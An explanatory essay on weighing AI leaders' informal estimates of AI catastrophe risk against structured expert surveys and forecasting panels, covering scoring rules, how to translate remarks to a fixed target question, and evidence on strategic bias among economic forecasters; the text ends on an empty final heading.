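# How much weight to give AI leaders' off-the-cuff risk estimates compared with structured expert elicitation

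## Two ways experts put a number on AI catastrophe

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence have stated a probability that it will end in catastrophe, which may mean human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. They give most of these estimates in interviews, at conferences and on social media. Research groups collect similar estimates more systematically by putting one written question to hundreds of specialists and publishing the spread of answers. The two kinds of estimate often differ, so anyone who needs a single number has to decide how much to rely on each.

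Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a conference audience in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", Axios reported in *Amodei on AI*. Specialists on a standing panel gave much lower figures in a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the probability of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI advances slowly and 10% if it advances rapidly.

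### The event to forecast

Some of that gap may have nothing to do with optimism or pessimism. Things could go "really, really badly" without mass death, and mass death is what the panel had to judge. So the forecaster has to fix the event before comparing anything. A target question is the exact event, deadline and conditions for which the forecaster wants a probability, and from here on it is always this one:

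> What is the probability that AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of people within a five-year period before 2100?

A death toll of 10% of the people now alive would exceed 800 million. An AI takeover, a permanent dictatorship or the end of paid work would not meet that threshold if nearly everyone survived, though many people would call any of these a catastrophe.

The target question follows the panel's wording, which slightly favours the panel because its answers need hardly any interpretation, while almost every public remark needs a lot. But the panel answered twice, once for slow AI progress and once for rapid progress, and the target question has no such condition. A forecaster who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would combine the panel's two medians into an estimate of roughly 6%.

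### Degrees of formality

An off-the-cuff statement is a probability or risk judgment that someone gives in an interview, talk, hearing or post, without a fixed question or procedure. Structured elicitation collects expert probabilities by a set procedure, with defined questions, chosen participants and a stated rule for combining the answers. Amodei's 25% is an off-the-cuff statement. The interviewer had asked for his "p(doom)", slang for a person's stated probability that AI ends in disaster. People often use the term without defining the disaster or the period.

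Off-the-cuff estimates can come from people who have thought carefully about the risk. Paul Christiano used to run alignment research at OpenAI, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Few people know the subject better. In November 2026 he told a podcast that an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. But nobody had defined what would count as a takeover, and Christiano was choosing between two orders of magnitude, which became "about 10%" in the headline.

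Other documents are more formal than a podcast but far less structured than expert elicitation. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a sentence, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reproduces, saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike interviewees, the signatories all endorsed the same words, but the sentence gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50%. A written essay gives its author time to define terms and explain his reasons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) aims to discuss the risks in a "careful and well-considered manner" and warns against "doomerism", but the essay is still one person's answer to a question he chose himself.

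More people, including lawyers, review a company's filings than its leaders' off-the-cuff remarks. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts more than 90 pages of risk factors, about a third of the prospectus. Neither journalist quotes a probability from them, and Nolan instead cites Amodei's public range of 10% to 25%, which leaves forecasters with a figure that has had less review. Companies also have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, so the warning is good evidence that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously but poor evidence of how likely it is.

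One form of structured elicitation is the one-shot survey. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and one version of their question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to that version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The definition of structured elicitation should include the rule for combining answers, because the headline number here is about three times as high if the organisers use the mean instead of the median.

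A deliberating panel also lets experts reconsider their answers. In the Delphi method, participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, 272 experts judged catastrophic harm at least 10% likely within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The researchers chose five years, according to MIT Sloan, because it is near enough for grounded judgment and far enough away to include emerging risks. They also kept the answers anonymous and reported them only in aggregate, to limit the influence of individual interests. These are good practices, but the result is of little help with the target question, because "catastrophic" in that study could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion. The target question's death toll is more than 800 times higher.

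The most formal method is the scored tournament, in which entrants know that the organisers will check their forecasts against events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and proven forecasters from June to October 2022. The institute's current panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), falls somewhere between a survey and a tournament. Its members answer repeatedly and write out their reasons, and many of the questions have near deadlines, so the members' accuracy will gradually become visible. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has over 300 experts, 60 forecasters with strong records and 1,400 members of the public.

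Formal procedures go wrong too. The institute first reported that LEAP's average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A reader then noticed that the survey had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" and someone who only thinks it likely would give the same answer, so the answers can't be converted into a probability. The institute corrected its report. The reader could catch the mistake only because the institute had published the wording of the question, and interviews rarely leave anything comparable to check.

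### Scoring a probability

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose 20 of 100 possible events occur. A forecaster who says 20% for every event is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. A second forecaster says 60% for 20 of the events, of which 12 occur, and 10% for the other 80, of which 8 occur. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts are much more useful.

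The Brier score captures both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The first forecaster scores 0.16 and the second 0.12. A third, who sorts the events exactly as the second does but says 90% and 1% instead of 60% and 10%, scores 0.144. Overconfidence therefore eliminates more than half of the advantage over the first forecaster that the third would have had from sorting the events well.

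Brier scores separate small probabilities poorly. If an event fails to happen, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.01, a difference that ordinary luck on one other question would swamp. Yet for a catastrophe the difference between 2% and 10% matters a great deal. Log odds make it easier to see. They are the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability:

| Probability | Odds | Log odds (natural logarithm) |
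|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

On this scale independent pieces of evidence simply add up. Each contributes the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Moving from 2% to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5.4. Moving from 10% to 25% takes a ratio of only 3. So the panel's two medians lie further apart than its higher median and Amodei's remark, although in percentage points it looks the other way round. The scale also helps with Christiano's phrase. The halfway point between 1% and 10% in log odds is about 3%, so on a literal reading "more like" 10% than 1% fits anything above that. (He put the risk at well over 10% if developers race ahead without precautions, so he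 probably did not mean 4%.)

### Experts and superforecasters

Structured studies usually recruit domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, not for a forecasting record. LEAP's include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of the leading AI companies. Superforecasters have top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on events within a year or two. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, some of LEAP's superforecasters first proved themselves in a geopolitical tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services.

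Domain experts know how an AI system might fail, but they may never have learned whether events they give a 10% chance happen one time in ten or one time in fifty. Superforecasters have had that feedback hundreds of times, on elections, wars and prices. Neither group has a proven record on questions like AI catastrophe, which has no precedent and is being forecast up to seven decades ahead. Heads of AI companies are closer to domain experts than to superforecasters, but they have better access to unreleased systems than most experts and a larger stake in what people believe.

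### What nobody can check

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Gold (2026) objected that nobody has observed such an event and that no field has a record of predicting one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that p(doom) has no standard method and rests only on each person's judgment of timelines, technical difficulty and government. Even Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, says that people who give these estimates are "really just making a wild guess" (quoted from CNN in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

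Gold is right about the missing record, but the objection applies to the panel as much as to the post. Combining 300 guesses cancels out individual quirks but doesn't remove any error that all 300 share.

Waiting will not help much either. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, that outcome will have had a probability of 75% under Amodei's estimate of 25%, and 98% under the panel's estimate of 2%. More than seventy years of safety would therefore favour the panel's figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 to 1. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, but it would come too late to improve the forecast.

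A forecaster who has to give an estimate can't follow the advice in Gold's title and drop the numbers altogether. They have to rely on indirect evidence: the method behind a number, the incentives of whoever gave it, and the record of the same people on questions that have resolved. None of this evidence reliably favours the formal source. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing shortly before Anthropic's share sale, while others saw it as a public relations blunder. Those readings imply opposite incentives. Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts' forecasts were better but still too slow, and company leaders'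 were only slightly too fast.

That result concerns the pace of AI, and someone who predicts pace well may still misjudge the danger. But the panel's median estimate rises from 2% to 10% if progress is rapid, so a forecaster impressed by the leaders' record on pace has a reason to move towards 10%. That record gives much less support to an estimate of 25%.

### What "weight" means

A source's weight is how far it should move a forecaster's own estimate. Suppose a forecaster starts at 5% and then hears Amodei's 25%, assuming for now that both refer to the target question. A weight of zero leaves the estimate at 5%, and a weight of one moves it to 25%. A weight of 0.1 moves it a tenth of the distance in log odds, to about 6%, and a weight of 0.5 moves it to about 12%.

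A forecaster can give an expert's estimate low weight without doubting the expert's knowledge. The estimate may be about a different event from the one being forecast, or it may add little to what the forecaster has already counted. If Hinton and Amodei base their figures on the same arguments, the second figure the forecaster hears should change the forecast less than the first did.

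## Pinning down what event a public remark refers to

Before giving Amodei's 25% any weight, a forecaster has to work out what it is 25% of. Speakers rarely make that clear, and journalists who repeat the number often fill the gap with a guess. To avoid inheriting those guesses, the forecaster can keep a short record of each remark:

1. Find the recording or a full transcript, and copy out the question as well as the answer.
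2. Note the event, in the speaker's own words.
3. Note the deadline.
4. Note any conditions, such as "if someone builds superintelligence" or "if governments do nothing".
5. Note whether the number is an independent impression, which is what a person would believe on their own reasoning alone, or already allows for the views of others.

If the speaker left out a detail, the right entry is "not stated". Guesses belong in a later step, where the forecaster can vary them and see how much the answer changes.

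Short quotations tend to leave out the conditions attached to a remark. People often quote Hinton's 2023 remark that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* gives the lines around it. Hinton went on to say that sensible people would try to develop AI so that this doesn't happen, and that he worried about a political system that "needs everybody to be sensible". He had just been talking about Putin and autonomous weapons.

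Transcripts contain mistakes too. A machine transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) turns Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, into "Sam Ullman". The same kind of error can turn "fifteen" into "fifty", so numbers that matter are worth checking against the recording.

### What Amodei counted as going badly

Amodei gave his 25% estimate on stage in September 2025. Axios reported that he replied "I really hate that term" when the interviewer asked for his p(doom), and that he also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". He named no deadline or conditions.

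The two percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for a mediocre future. Perhaps Amodei was speaking loosely, or perhaps "really, really badly" covers everything short of a very good outcome, including futures in which hardly anyone dies. In either case, he did not give a 25% chance of mass death.

He had been a little more specific in October 2023. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, quotes him as putting the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10% and 25%. This describes the scale of the event but not its type, so it could include a permanent world dictatorship or a pandemic. His 2025 figure is the top of that range. He may have become more worried, or he may have given a single number just because the interviewer asked for one.

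Later writers defined the event more precisely than Amodei had. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, reports Amodei's 25% as the chance that the future "(i.e., our existence)" goes really badly. The parenthetical turns a remark about an undefined bad outcome into one about extinction.

### Musk's deadline

In a March 2025 exchange printed by ControlAI, Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Musk answered "20% likely, maybe 10%". When Cruz asked about the timeframe, Musk said "5 to 10 years". Cruz supplied the event and had to ask for the deadline, but The Spectator's *Elon Musk's AI predictions should terrify us* runs the two answers together, so Musk seems to have volunteered the deadline.

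Thanks to Cruz, this is one of the better-specified remarks from the head of an AI company. But Musk has given the same number for a different event. According to The Spectator, he told a conference in Riyadh in October 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". AI could go bad without annihilating anyone, so the two probabilities should differ, unless Musk counts only annihilation as going bad.

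The target question runs to 2100, but Musk's estimate covers only five to ten years, so converting it requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years grows to about 55% by 2100, and a 20% risk over five years grows to about 96%. If nearly all the danger falls in the few years when AI first overtakes people, the figure for 2100 is barely higher than Musk's original 10% to 20%. His other statements fit the second assumption better, since he told The Economist in 2026 that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, but nothing he told Cruz settles which assumption is right.

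The record should also include the date of the remark. When The Economist's interviewer reminded Musk of his 10% to 20% estimate and asked whether he had changed his view, he neither repeated the number nor withdrew it. He said that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to "look on the bright side". Asked again whether he still held the figure, he talked about the heat death of the universe.

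### Hinton's two numbers

In June 2024 Hinton took questions from METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said he actually put the existential threat at more than 50%, but doesn't say so because other people think it is lower. He arrived at 10% to 20% by taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew.

The figure above 50% is Hinton's independent impression, and the lower one is his view after taking other experts' opinions into account. Neither is wrong, and a forecaster should record both. Someone relying on Hinton alone should prefer the 10% to 20%. Someone combining his estimate with those of other experts should use the figure above 50%, because the lower one already reflects their opinions and would count them twice.

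As a rough calculation, suppose Hinton's own view was 50%, his final figure was 15%, and he gave his own view and the others' combined view equal weight in log odds. He must then have put the others' view at about 3%. If he gave them three quarters of the weight, he put it at about 9%. Either way, much of the 15% is Hinton's guess at what his colleagues believe, and a survey of those colleagues is a better source for that.

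The event Hinton is estimating also changes. At METR it was "the existential threat", which he had described in 2023, in a remark quoted by ControlAI, as humanity getting wiped out by an intelligence that decides to take control. Fortune reported that he told CBS there was a 10% to 20% chance that AIs "take over", which people could survive. Royle gives the same 10% to 20% as the odds of extinction within three decades. These events can't all be equally likely unless every takeover kills everyone within thirty years. Hinton probably uses "10 to 20%" to mean that the danger is serious but not the most likely outcome, which would fit his own description of such figures as wild guesses.

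### Comparisons and "not zero"

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and now runs AMI Labs, tends to answer with a comparison. According to Axios, he has called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* records him as thinking it less likely than an asteroid.

A comparison puts an upper limit on the speaker's estimate, but that limit depends on how likely the other disaster is. A forecaster who thinks a nuclear holocaust this century has a 5% chance learns only that LeCun's estimate is well under 5%. If the same forecaster puts an extinction-level asteroid at one in a million, the second comparison puts LeCun's estimate below one in a million. The two limits differ by a factor of 50,000, and strictly the forecaster would need LeCun's own estimates for war and asteroids to use either. The comparisons do show that LeCun considers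 the risk very small. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said LeCun's reason is that people will build AIs to be obedient and so will always be in control. This assumption about what engineers will do belongs under "conditions".

Forlini (2026) reports LeCun's latest remark in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. "Zero concerns" describes how worried he is, so it would be a mistake to record it as a probability of zero. People can be unconcerned about a small risk, or about a large one they expect others to deal with.

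Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, was asked about human extinction in August 2026 and gave no number. "It's not zero," she told Royle, and anything beyond that would be "just me guessing". Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would say the same as someone who puts it at 30%, so the likelihood ratio between those two views is close to 1 and the remark should not change a forecaster's estimate. It is evidence that not everyone inside the leading companies dismisses the risk, but Ibrahim had already shown that by signing the 2023 extinction statement.

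### What lists of p(doom) values leave out

Several websites collect these remarks, but their lists are not enough for a forecaster to rely on alone. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns on its list that people use different definitions and often give no time horizon. It still ranks their estimates on one scale, alongside the risks of one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumps and a shark attack in a given year. Risks over one year can't be directly compared with risks that have no end date.

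Three sources each give only one of Hinton's two numbers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only the figure of more than 50%. ControlAI also includes his explanation that others think the risk is lower, but stops before the 10% to 20%. Axios lists only the 10% to 20%. Readers of the first two will think Hinton considers catastrophe more likely than not, and readers of Axios won't learn that his own view is above 50%.

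The same pages get other things right. ControlAI prints Cruz's questions as well as Musk's answers. The book's website makes clear that an estimate of "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, dates from 2011 and applies to the year after something like human-level AI arrives. A bare entry of "5–50%" would leave out both the date and the period the estimate covers.

Lists of these estimates also leave out people who decline to give a number, and careful quoting can't fix that. If those who refuse, as Ibrahim did, tend to think the risk is lower (or higher) than those who answer, the average of any such list will be off by an unknown amount. The lists are useful for finding remarks, but the forecaster should take the numbers from the originals.

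### Translating a remark to the target question

Once the record is complete, the forecaster can compare each event with the target question, whose threshold is more than 10% of people dead within five years.

| Remark | Event | Deadline | Bearing on the target question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2025: 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Event is broader, so only a share of the 25% counts |
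| Musk, 2025: 10% to 20% | Killer robots annihilate humanity | 5 to 10 years | Event is narrower, so the number is a minimum |
| Hinton, 2024: above 50%, or 10% to 20% | "The existential threat" | Not stated | A minimum if he meant extinction before 2100 |
| LeCun: less likely than other disasters | Doom or extinction | Not stated | Limits extinction, but not smaller catastrophes |
| Ibrahim, 2026: "not zero" | Human extinction | Not stated | None |

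An estimate for a narrow event sets a minimum for any broader event that includes it. Anyone who gives a 10% chance that AI kills everybody within ten years must, to be consistent, give at least 10% to an event with a lower death threshold and a later deadline. Hubinger's estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, has the same form, so taken literally it puts him above 10% on the target question. But the literal reading may be too generous, because Axios notes that inside an AI company a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

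A good interview question can do most of the translating. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100. "Off the top of my head", she said, around 20%, as the If Anyone Builds It website records. If her risk is typical, 20% is also the share of people she expects AI to kill, averaged over all possible futures. Even if AI killed just under 10% of people in every future without a large catastrophe, the large catastrophe would still need a probability of at least 11% to bring the average up to 20%. (This assumes that the deaths come close together. Deaths spread over seventy years could miss the five-year limit.)

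Amodei's remark takes more work, because his event is broader than the target. The forecaster has to estimate what share of "really, really badly" outcomes would meet the threshold:

> Probability of the target event = probability that things go really badly × share of those outcomes that meet the target

In principle there is a second term, for mass death in futures that don't go badly, but we can ignore it because nobody would describe a future in which AI kills 800 million people as going "really, really well".

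Suppose a third of the bad outcomes meet every requirement of the target question. Then 25% becomes about 8%. It helps to estimate that share one requirement at a time. A forecaster might guess that half of the bad outcomes involve enough deaths within five years, that 90% of those come before 2100, and that AI is the direct cause in three quarters of what remains. Multiplying these gives about 34%, so three moderate-looking guesses together remove about two thirds of the original estimate.

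Other guesses are just as easy to defend. The last column below applies the same shares to the bottom of Amodei's 2023 range.

| Share meeting the target | 25% becomes | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.5% | 1% |
| One quarter | 6% | 2.5% |
| One third | 8% | 3% |
| One half | 12.5% | 5% |
| Three quarters | 19% | 7.5% |

From the top to the bottom of the middle column, the estimate changes by 2.2 in log odds. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% spans only 1.1. So the forecaster's guess about what Amodei meant adds more uncertainty than Amodei expressed about the risk.

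Whether Amodei disagrees with the expert panel also depends on this share. If 8% of bad outcomes meet the threshold, his 25% implies a 2% chance of such an outcome, which is the panel's median for slow AI progress. If 40% do, it implies a 10% chance, the median for rapid progress. He is more pessimistic than the median expert in both scenarios only if the share is above 40%.

Amodei hasn't published an estimate of how much of his 25% the target event accounts for, but Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for two similar events in 2023, which the If Anyone Builds It website quotes. He put the probability that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, and the probability that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same period at 46%. The first is 43% of the second, and applying that share to Amodei's 25% would give about 11%. Christiano's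 threshold of "most humans" is much higher than the target question's 10%, so his share for the target might be larger still. But "really, really badly" may include milder outcomes than an irreversibly ruined future, which would make Amodei's share smaller. One third is a reasonable middle value, and anything from a fifth to a half would be defensible.

The forecaster should use the share of AI disasters that Amodei would expect to be deadly. If the forecaster thinks most would kill no one but Amodei thinks most would be deadly, using the forecaster's share mixes two people's opinions, and the forecaster may then mistake the result for independent support.

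Translating a remark into a probability for the event being forecast can matter more than the weight the remark gets. A forecaster who started at 5% and gave the untranslated 25% a weight of 0.5 moved to about 12%. With the translated 8%, the same forecaster moves only to 6.5% at that weight, and would reach only 8% even at a weight of one.

When a remark is conditional, forecasters also have to multiply by the probability of the condition. Axios reported that Christiano wrote in September 2026 that he expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence for good if alignment is no more robust by the time people build it, and that most people could then die. To calculate the overall probability of that outcome, a forecaster needs the probability that people build superintelligence before 2100 without more robust alignment, the probability that they lose control of it for good if they do,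 and the probability that most people die if that happens. For example, if these are 40%, 70% and 50%, the result is 14%. Christiano gave none of the three, although the word "expect" suggests that he puts the second above one half.

### Whether p(doom) is worth asking for

Some of the people most worried about AI don't want people to ask for a p(doom). Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, advised in 2008 against presenting a vague feeling as a calculated probability. He suggests instead asking people what minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Unlike a percentage, the answer would show how they think the danger works.

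The If Anyone Builds It website adds that a single number doesn't show whether disaster depends on what people do. One researcher might think the risk is 50% whatever governments do. Another might think it is 90% without an international treaty and 10% with one, and put the chance of a treaty at one half. Both would have a p(doom) of 50%, but only the second would have a reason to campaign for the treaty. According to the site, a public that hears only the 50% may conclude that nothing can be done, and so help to bring the disaster about.

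Critics on the forum LessWrong asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant in his replacement question, and pointed out that several different policies might each be enough, in which case none of them is necessary. The question is also much harder to answer on the spot. The answer would be a list of policies, which a forecaster can't use in a calculation until someone estimates how likely governments are to adopt them and how well they would work.

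Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, objects that "p(doom)" could refer to an AI takeover, human extinction, extinction caused by a takeover, or the loss of everything valuable in the future. He thinks the probabilities of these differ a good deal. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, adds that people also leave the time horizon unclear and confuse their independent view with their final one. He says that high figures have become a way to signal membership among people who worry about AI. King isn't against probabilities, but he advises people to describe exactly which events they mean. An interviewer can easily remove the ambiguity by naming the event and the deadline, as Krakovna's did.

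*In partial defence of p(doom)* makes the best case for continuing to ask people for their p(doom). Its author asks people at AI companies for the number to decide what to talk about next. An answer below 1% suggests to the author that the person doesn't know the arguments, while after an answer of 80% the conversation can go straight to what the person should do about it. The author mainly wants to get to "why?" and says that calibration "is not interesting" in this context. The author's own figure is about 80%, and the author admits to being badly uncalibrated on such things.

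That seems fine as a way to start a conversation, although anyone who takes a low number as a sign of ignorance will have trouble learning from LeCun, whose number is low. But a forecaster cares about calibration, and usually reads the number in an article, without the follow-up "why?". If the speaker can still be reached, it is better to send them the target question and ask for their own probability, before they adjust for other people's estimates.

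## Judging what a public number reveals about the speaker's belief

Even when a forecaster knows which event a remark refers to, the number may not be what the speaker believes, even if nobody is lying. Imagine a researcher whose own estimate for the target question is 6%. A podcast host asks for her p(doom) and mentions that Hinton says 10% to 20%. Her 6% now seems complacent, and her estimate drifts upwards. Psychologists call this anchoring, when a number someone has already seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Most of her colleagues say about 10%, so she won't look foolish if she says the same. She also runs a safety team that needs money and staff, and a low number would make its work seem less urgent. She says "maybe 10%". Two years later her own estimate has fallen to 3%, but when a journalist asks whether she stands by her 10%, she says yes because that is easier than explaining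 what changed.

All these pressures can also push a number down. The host might have mentioned LeCun instead, or the company's lawyers might have asked her to be careful before a share sale. So a forecaster can't correct for them by cutting every public estimate by the same amount.

Journalists can keep repeating an old number without checking with the speaker. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, for example, repeated the 10% to 25% range Amodei gave in 2023.

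### Why a forecaster who wants to look good shades her forecast

Economists have studied the effect of reputation on forecasts more closely than anyone else, because professional forecasters publish growth and inflation forecasts that anyone can later compare with the outcome. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) concluded that a forecaster who wants to seem well informed won't report what she believes.

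Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, and an economist has private evidence pointing to 6%. If her evidence is as reliable as the public expectation, her best forecast is halfway between them, at 4%. Her clients see only her forecast and, later, the actual growth rate. They infer from these how good her evidence was, and judge her by that.

Clients who assume the forecaster is honest will infer from a forecast of 4% that her evidence pointed to 6%. But she expects growth of about 4%, so evidence pointing to 6% will probably turn out to be two points off. She would seem better informed if her clients thought the evidence had pointed to 4%, and she can make them think so by forecasting 3%. Wanting to look accurate therefore gives her a reason to shift her forecast towards what everybody already believes.

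Sensible clients will see through this, so they can't take any exact forecast at face value. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) explain in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* that a forecaster can still credibly tell clients whether her evidence lies above or below the public expectation, but not how far. If AI researchers are in a similar position, "10%" and "25%" may both mean little more than "higher than most people think".

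Competition has the opposite effect. When a magazine profiles only the most accurate forecaster of the year, someone who is right along with fifty others gets little attention. Forecasters then give their private evidence too much weight, and the economist in the example might say 5%. In a model by Marinovic and colleagues that includes both motives, forecasters report honestly only if the two happen to cancel out.

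In the model, the audience eventually sees the outcome, but people who hear a p(doom) know only the number and who said it. Marinovic and colleagues describe earlier work by Prendergast and Stole that is closer to this situation. In that work, managers know how good their own information is, and the audience judges them without checking the result. The managers exaggerate because an extreme position makes them look well informed. That would apply to a sweeping dismissal of AI risk as much as to a very high estimate.

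*Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, offers some reassurance. It found that people who wanted to seem well informed reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, and an AI catastrophe is highly uncertain. But in the experiment, the people judging these reports could compare each one with what happened.

### Named and anonymous economists

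Marinovic and colleagues estimated which motive was stronger, using more than 1,300 growth forecasts that Business Week collected from 1972 to 2004. By their calculation, an economist who combined public and private information correctly would have given the private information a weight of about 0.13. The forecasters gave it 0.27, so their forecasts differed from the public expectation by about twice as much as their information justified. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary overconfidence would produce the same pattern.

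Forecasters with more to gain from publicity strayed further from the average forecast. Laster, Bennett and Geoum, in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, sorted 1,197 growth forecasts from a business newsletter by the forecaster's type of employer. Economists at industrial companies, who mainly forecast for internal planning, differed from the average by 0.37 percentage points. Independent consultants, for whom a press mention is free advertising, differed by 0.82 points. Straying rarely improved accuracy, since the average forecast beat 37 of the 38 firms with long records. Ashiya (2007), in *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters*, also found that 26 years of GDP forecasts fitted the publicity explanation.

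Lamont found in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* that forecasters became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and more established. According to The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996), they moved another 0.22 percentage points from the consensus for every ten years of experience. The change was greatest among 11 people who had founded consulting firms under their own names, while those who stayed with one employer changed little. The head of an AI company is more like those founders than like a staff economist, because the head's public profile is part of the company's value.

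If forecasters exaggerate to attract attention, they should stop when nobody can see their names, but the evidence that they do is weak. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test on the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's anonymous survey and found the opposite result. That would fit the idea that forecasters exaggerate only when they are named, but the two surveys differ in other ways too. Marinovic and colleagues found that the anonymous forecasts were even more spread out than the named ones. A possible reason, according to people in the industry, is that economists often send the anonymous survey the numbers they have already prepared for publication.

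Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, argue that professional forecasters' survey answers differ from what they really expect. Another set of slides with the same title, using the Philadelphia data, estimates that forecasters' honest beliefs are 30% to 100% less spread out than the forecasts they submit. So anonymity may do little for an AI survey if the participants have already publicly committed to a number.

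As a rough guide, suppose Amodei exaggerates as much as the Business Week economists did, so his distance from the consensus should be halved. If the consensus is 5% and his remark translates to 8% on the target question, his honest estimate would be a little over 6%. Nobody has shown that he exaggerates, but even if he does, this correction is much smaller than the earlier one for what he meant by the remark.

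### Interests that push in a known direction

Publicity rewards forecasters for being far from the average in either direction, while political and commercial interests can favour one direction. Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues (2023), in *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, matched named forecasters in a Wall Street Journal survey to voter registrations and political donations. Democrats' growth forecasts, relative to Republicans', were 0.4 percentage points higher when a Democrat held the White House than when a Republican did. Lakdawala, one of the co-authors, has since said that the gap appears only under Republican presidents and only in forecasts of GDP, not of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. He suggests this is because GDP is harder to predict. If he is right, estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, which is also hard to predict, may be prone to similar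 bias.

Marinovic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a theoretical model. When they add a reward for leaning one way, the forecaster's bias grows with private knowledge and shrinks as public information improves. AI company heads have a lot of private knowledge, and the public has little information to check their estimates against.

A listener who knows the direction and size of a bias can correct for it, but with AI leaders even the direction is unclear. A high number may frighten customers and prompt regulation, but it can also make the product seem powerful, attract staff who care about safety, or help bring in rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Discounting every high estimate as marketing assumes that these incentives push estimates up overall, which nobody has established.

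### Famous pundits

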